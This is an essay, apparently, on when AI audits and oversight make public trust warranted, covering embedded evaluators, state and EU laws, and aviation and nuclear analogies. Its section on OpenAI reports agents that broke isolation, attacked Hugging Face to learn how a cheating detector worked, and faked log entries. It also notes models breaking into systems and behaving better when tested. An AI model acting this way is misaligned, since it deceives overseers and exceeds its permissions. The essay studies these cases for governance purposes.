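Suppose two patients trust the same program, one because an independent body publishes the program's error rate every year and the other because of a friendly poster in the waiting room. Only the first patient's trust is warranted, even while the program works perfectly, because only that patient's trust would fall after the next figures came out if the program got worse.

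We can also ask whether people would trust oversight less if it got worse. They often wouldn't, because perceived control can differ from actual control. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | People feel that someone is in control | People feel that nobody is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can prevent harm | A bank reverses its AI's mistaken payments, and customers have seen it do so | Tax officials correct the AI's errors every day, but taxpayers believe a machine decides alone |
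| Overseers cannot prevent harm | An official signs every welfare decision unread, and claimants find the signature reassuring | A scheduling system has no working appeal, and the staff know it |

The claimants who find the signature reassuring have less reason to check their payments or to demand a better system. Green fears that requiring human review can create this false security. The taxpayers' mistake also does harm, because people may refuse a useful service and the tax office gets no credit for paying officials who really look. If outsiders can't tell careful officials from those who merely sign, an office that wants to save money will hire the second kind.

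### When passing an audit means something

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it invites outside experts to test its models partly to find blind spots and partly "to foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards". O'Neill's Gresham College lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, explains that testing can't foster trust directly, because other people decide whether to give it. An audit gives them a reason to trust only if it can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness.

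Passing an audit is good evidence that a developer is careful only if careless developers are much less likely to pass. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers are careful, and that an audit passes 90% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones. Then 45 careful and 10 careless developers pass, so a developer that passes has an 82% chance of being careful. If the audit instead passes 80% of the careless developers, 45 careful and 40 careless ones pass, and the chance is only 53%, barely above the 50% chance before the audit. The two audits could take the same amount of time and produce reports of the same length.

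The public therefore needs to know whether an auditor ever reports bad news. METR did so in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of automating its own research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. METR's later agreement that the catastrophic risks were low deserves more weight because METR had shown it was willing to disagree.

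### Who checks, and on whose terms

| Check | What the checker learns | Who pays | What the checker can compel | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety policy | Whatever the company decides to examine | The developer | Whatever its leaders accept | The policy and any reports the company publishes |
| METR inside Anthropic | Almost as much as Anthropic's own risk teams | METR, from donations | Nothing | METR's reports, with some redactions |
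| Britain's AISI | What developers agree to share | British taxpayers | Nothing | The findings it publishes |
| Audit required by law | Whether the company follows the rules | Usually the company | The access that the law grants | Often only a summary or an opinion |
| Incident reporting to a state | What the company or someone else reports | A public agency | Reports, by threatening fines | Often little, unless the agency publishes the reports |

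The evaluators who see most have no legal power, and the authorities with legal power mostly receive documents that companies write.

A company can also change its own safety policy. Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it, but anyone who had relied on the pledge had no say in the decision.

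Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, are meant to make such promises easier to check. Dario Amodei pledged in September to let them into Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those its own risk teams use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

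Redactions can still remove a lot, as they did from METR's autumn assessment. But METR was able to tell readers that a lot had been removed, so they know how much they are taking on trust.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. But banks cannot dismiss these examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures that regulators have developed over decades, whereas six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

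Money can compromise an evaluator as well. METR doesn't take payment from the companies for such assessments, and in August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture may well do honest work, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a favourable finding is deserved or was made to protect the partnership.

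OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

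Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Employees also have to feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three of them in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't settle who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who has read about the dismissals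 may say less to the next evaluator.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, extends outside evaluation beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team test the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of these measures. *US AI accord* (Kumari) notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and how. The accord is only one page long so far, but the government's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of the force's creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's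 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the Accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and she would benefit from stricter requirements. Two California bills from 2025 offer possible answers. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. Neither was in force in November 2026.

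A government institute avoids the commercial conflicts but may still lack access. When Britain's AISI tested GPT-5.5 before release, its experts took six hours to find a way around all of OpenAI's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it then fixed the problem. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

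### Powers that companies cannot refuse

Laws can require companies to provide information they would rather keep to themselves. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates and duties for the American states.

| Law | In effect | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
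| EU AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and have it withdrawn |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Requirements similar to California's, plus independent audits of compliance |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, regular risk summaries |

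The Commission has the strongest powers of these. It can appoint independent experts to examine a model, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The power to demand access matters more than the fine, because AISI lacked that power with GPT-5.5. But the Commission has had it only since August, and it won't reassure anyone until the Commission uses it.

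New York's fines are much smaller, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the maximum fine is at most about 0.6% of a year's revenue. The law may work better as a source of information. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) explains that large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. Anyone, including an employee or a victim, may also report a suspected incident.

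New York has started preparing for enforcement. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal is open and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November. A new state research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced systems and help review the companies' safety frameworks.

The reporting deadline would have made little difference in July 2026. A company has 72 hours to report after it learns of a critical incident or has good reason to believe one occurred, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI's long delay came before it understood what its agents had done. Reporting laws help other people learn from what a company has noticed, but for the company to notice more, somebody has to test its monitoring.

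### What outsiders found at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist learned in six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had an impossible task. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers.

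The investigators also found that at least 7% of the records they examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests, but overseers who rely on logs need to know that agents could do this.

Outside scrutiny improved the evidence as well as the explanation. OpenAI first provided about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them almost 1,200 records chosen by a broader search. They then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and concluded from this that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Readers of a company's own report usually have no such estimate of how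 much is missing.

Something similar happened at Anthropic. It had searched roughly 141,000 records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and it disclosed three. While preparing records to share with METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for outside review had exposed a gap in the company's own search before METR examined anything.

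The investigation at OpenAI also depended heavily on OpenAI. The company agreed to seven questions, one of which it had suggested. The agreement didn't cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. In July METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need, including, according to The Decoder, running every model involved and searching the training data. But the investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

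Wijk and colleagues didn't take payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models because they couldn't have read so many records themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and it was also the model that powered the other 5% of the agents. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They found no case in which it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

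OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They stand by those conclusions, but admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have had much less reason to worry about this.

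### Lessons from aircraft and nuclear power

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident. It can subpoena evidence, and it publishes its findings. Because it is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which makes the rules, it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It still needs help from the manufacturer, whose engineers know the aircraft best and usually take part, but the manufacturer can't stop an investigation or edit the report.

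Pilots and air traffic controllers can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has run the reporting system since 1976 and removes names from the reports. In return for a prompt report, the FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation, though not for a crime. This gives people a reason to report problems before anyone gets hurt.

At least two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at each American nuclear power station, and the commission can shut a reactor down. The operators pay most of the commission's costs through compulsory fees. Inspectors can therefore be independent even when the industry funds them, provided that a company can't choose its inspector or withhold payment after a bad report, both of which Anthropic can do with Accenture.

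These arrangements have failed too. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA left much of the approval work to Boeing's employees. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software. Regulators who rely on a company's staff because the staff know the product best can end up knowing only what the company tells them, and AI evaluators face the same risk.

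AI is also harder to inspect than aircraft. Aircraft of one type behave much alike, and engineers agree on what a safe wing has to withstand. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford University says evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. An AI model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested, which a wing can't do. And an aircraft type stays in service for decades, so airlines can use what investigators learn from a crash, while an AI developer may have replaced the model before the investigators finish. The lesson from aviation that applies best to AI is about who has the right to demand evidence, which doesn't depend on how good the tests are.

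### Does admitting failures cost trust?

Being open about mistakes seems to reduce trust, at least at first. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people trusted an adviser less after seeing a mistake, even though somebody had corrected it. But hospitals have found that admitting errors can prevent legal claims. After the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault, Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell by about a third. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan at the time, so the policy may explain only part of the drop. Fewer claims also don't necessarily mean more trust, and a patient who hears the truth from her doctor is better placed to judge it than a newspaper reader who learns that an AI agent broke into a company.

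Neither result settles whether the public will reward AI companies for openness. The more immediate problem is that a count of admitted failures can make the more careful company look worse. Suppose one company searches 141,000 records and reports four incidents, while another searches none and reports none. People who compare only the totals will trust the second company more, which gives its managers a reason not to search. To judge which company to trust, people need to know how thoroughly each one searched and whether anyone outside the company checked the search.

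A duty to report reduces this disadvantage because competitors have to disclose incidents too. The duty works only if the authorities can discover incidents that a company hides or never looks for. New York gives them one way to do this by letting anyone file a report, and California makes it safer for employees to speak up by protecting whistleblowers.

### Ritual and delay

Critics of auditing object that it can become a ritual, and O'Neill shares some of this worry. In *Onora O’Neill*, a Times Higher Education interview, she says that measures meant to hold universities to account created perverse incentives, as universities kept worrying about their scores. An AI developer could respond in the same way. If auditors count how many safety alerts remain open, staff can close alerts without fixing the underlying problems, which will improve the figures while making oversight worse.

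One remedy is to make the check hard to prepare for. METR and Redwood did this when they spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring. Evaluators can also keep their test questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests of a Google model in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, the company cannot see the evaluator's questions, so it can't train the model on them. It also describes four levels of assurance defined by AVERI, an institute that develops standards for AI audits. If auditors had to state which level their audit met, a company would find it harder to present a quick review of its documents as a deep inspection.

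The other common objection is that rules slow down useful work. Reports take staff time, and a delayed release postpones a model's benefits as well as its risks. Companies also have to meet requirements that differ by state, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the Trump administration wants a single federal law instead. That would address the complaint about duplication but wouldn't settle how strict the law should be.

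The American state laws limit the burden by placing most of their duties on the largest developers, which can easily afford a compliance department. Incidents are also expensive, and they forced OpenAI to stop training twice. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in Global Security Mag, says companies that fear oversight will slow them down forget that a model going rogue is a business risk.

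A shortage of evaluators could make both objections come true. If Illinois requires audits before enough people know how to do them, companies will either wait months for a competent auditor or hire one who signs whatever they provide. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is "as always" money, because nobody has settled who will fund these evaluators. Compulsory fees like those in the nuclear industry would be one way to train and pay more evaluators without letting each company choose its own.
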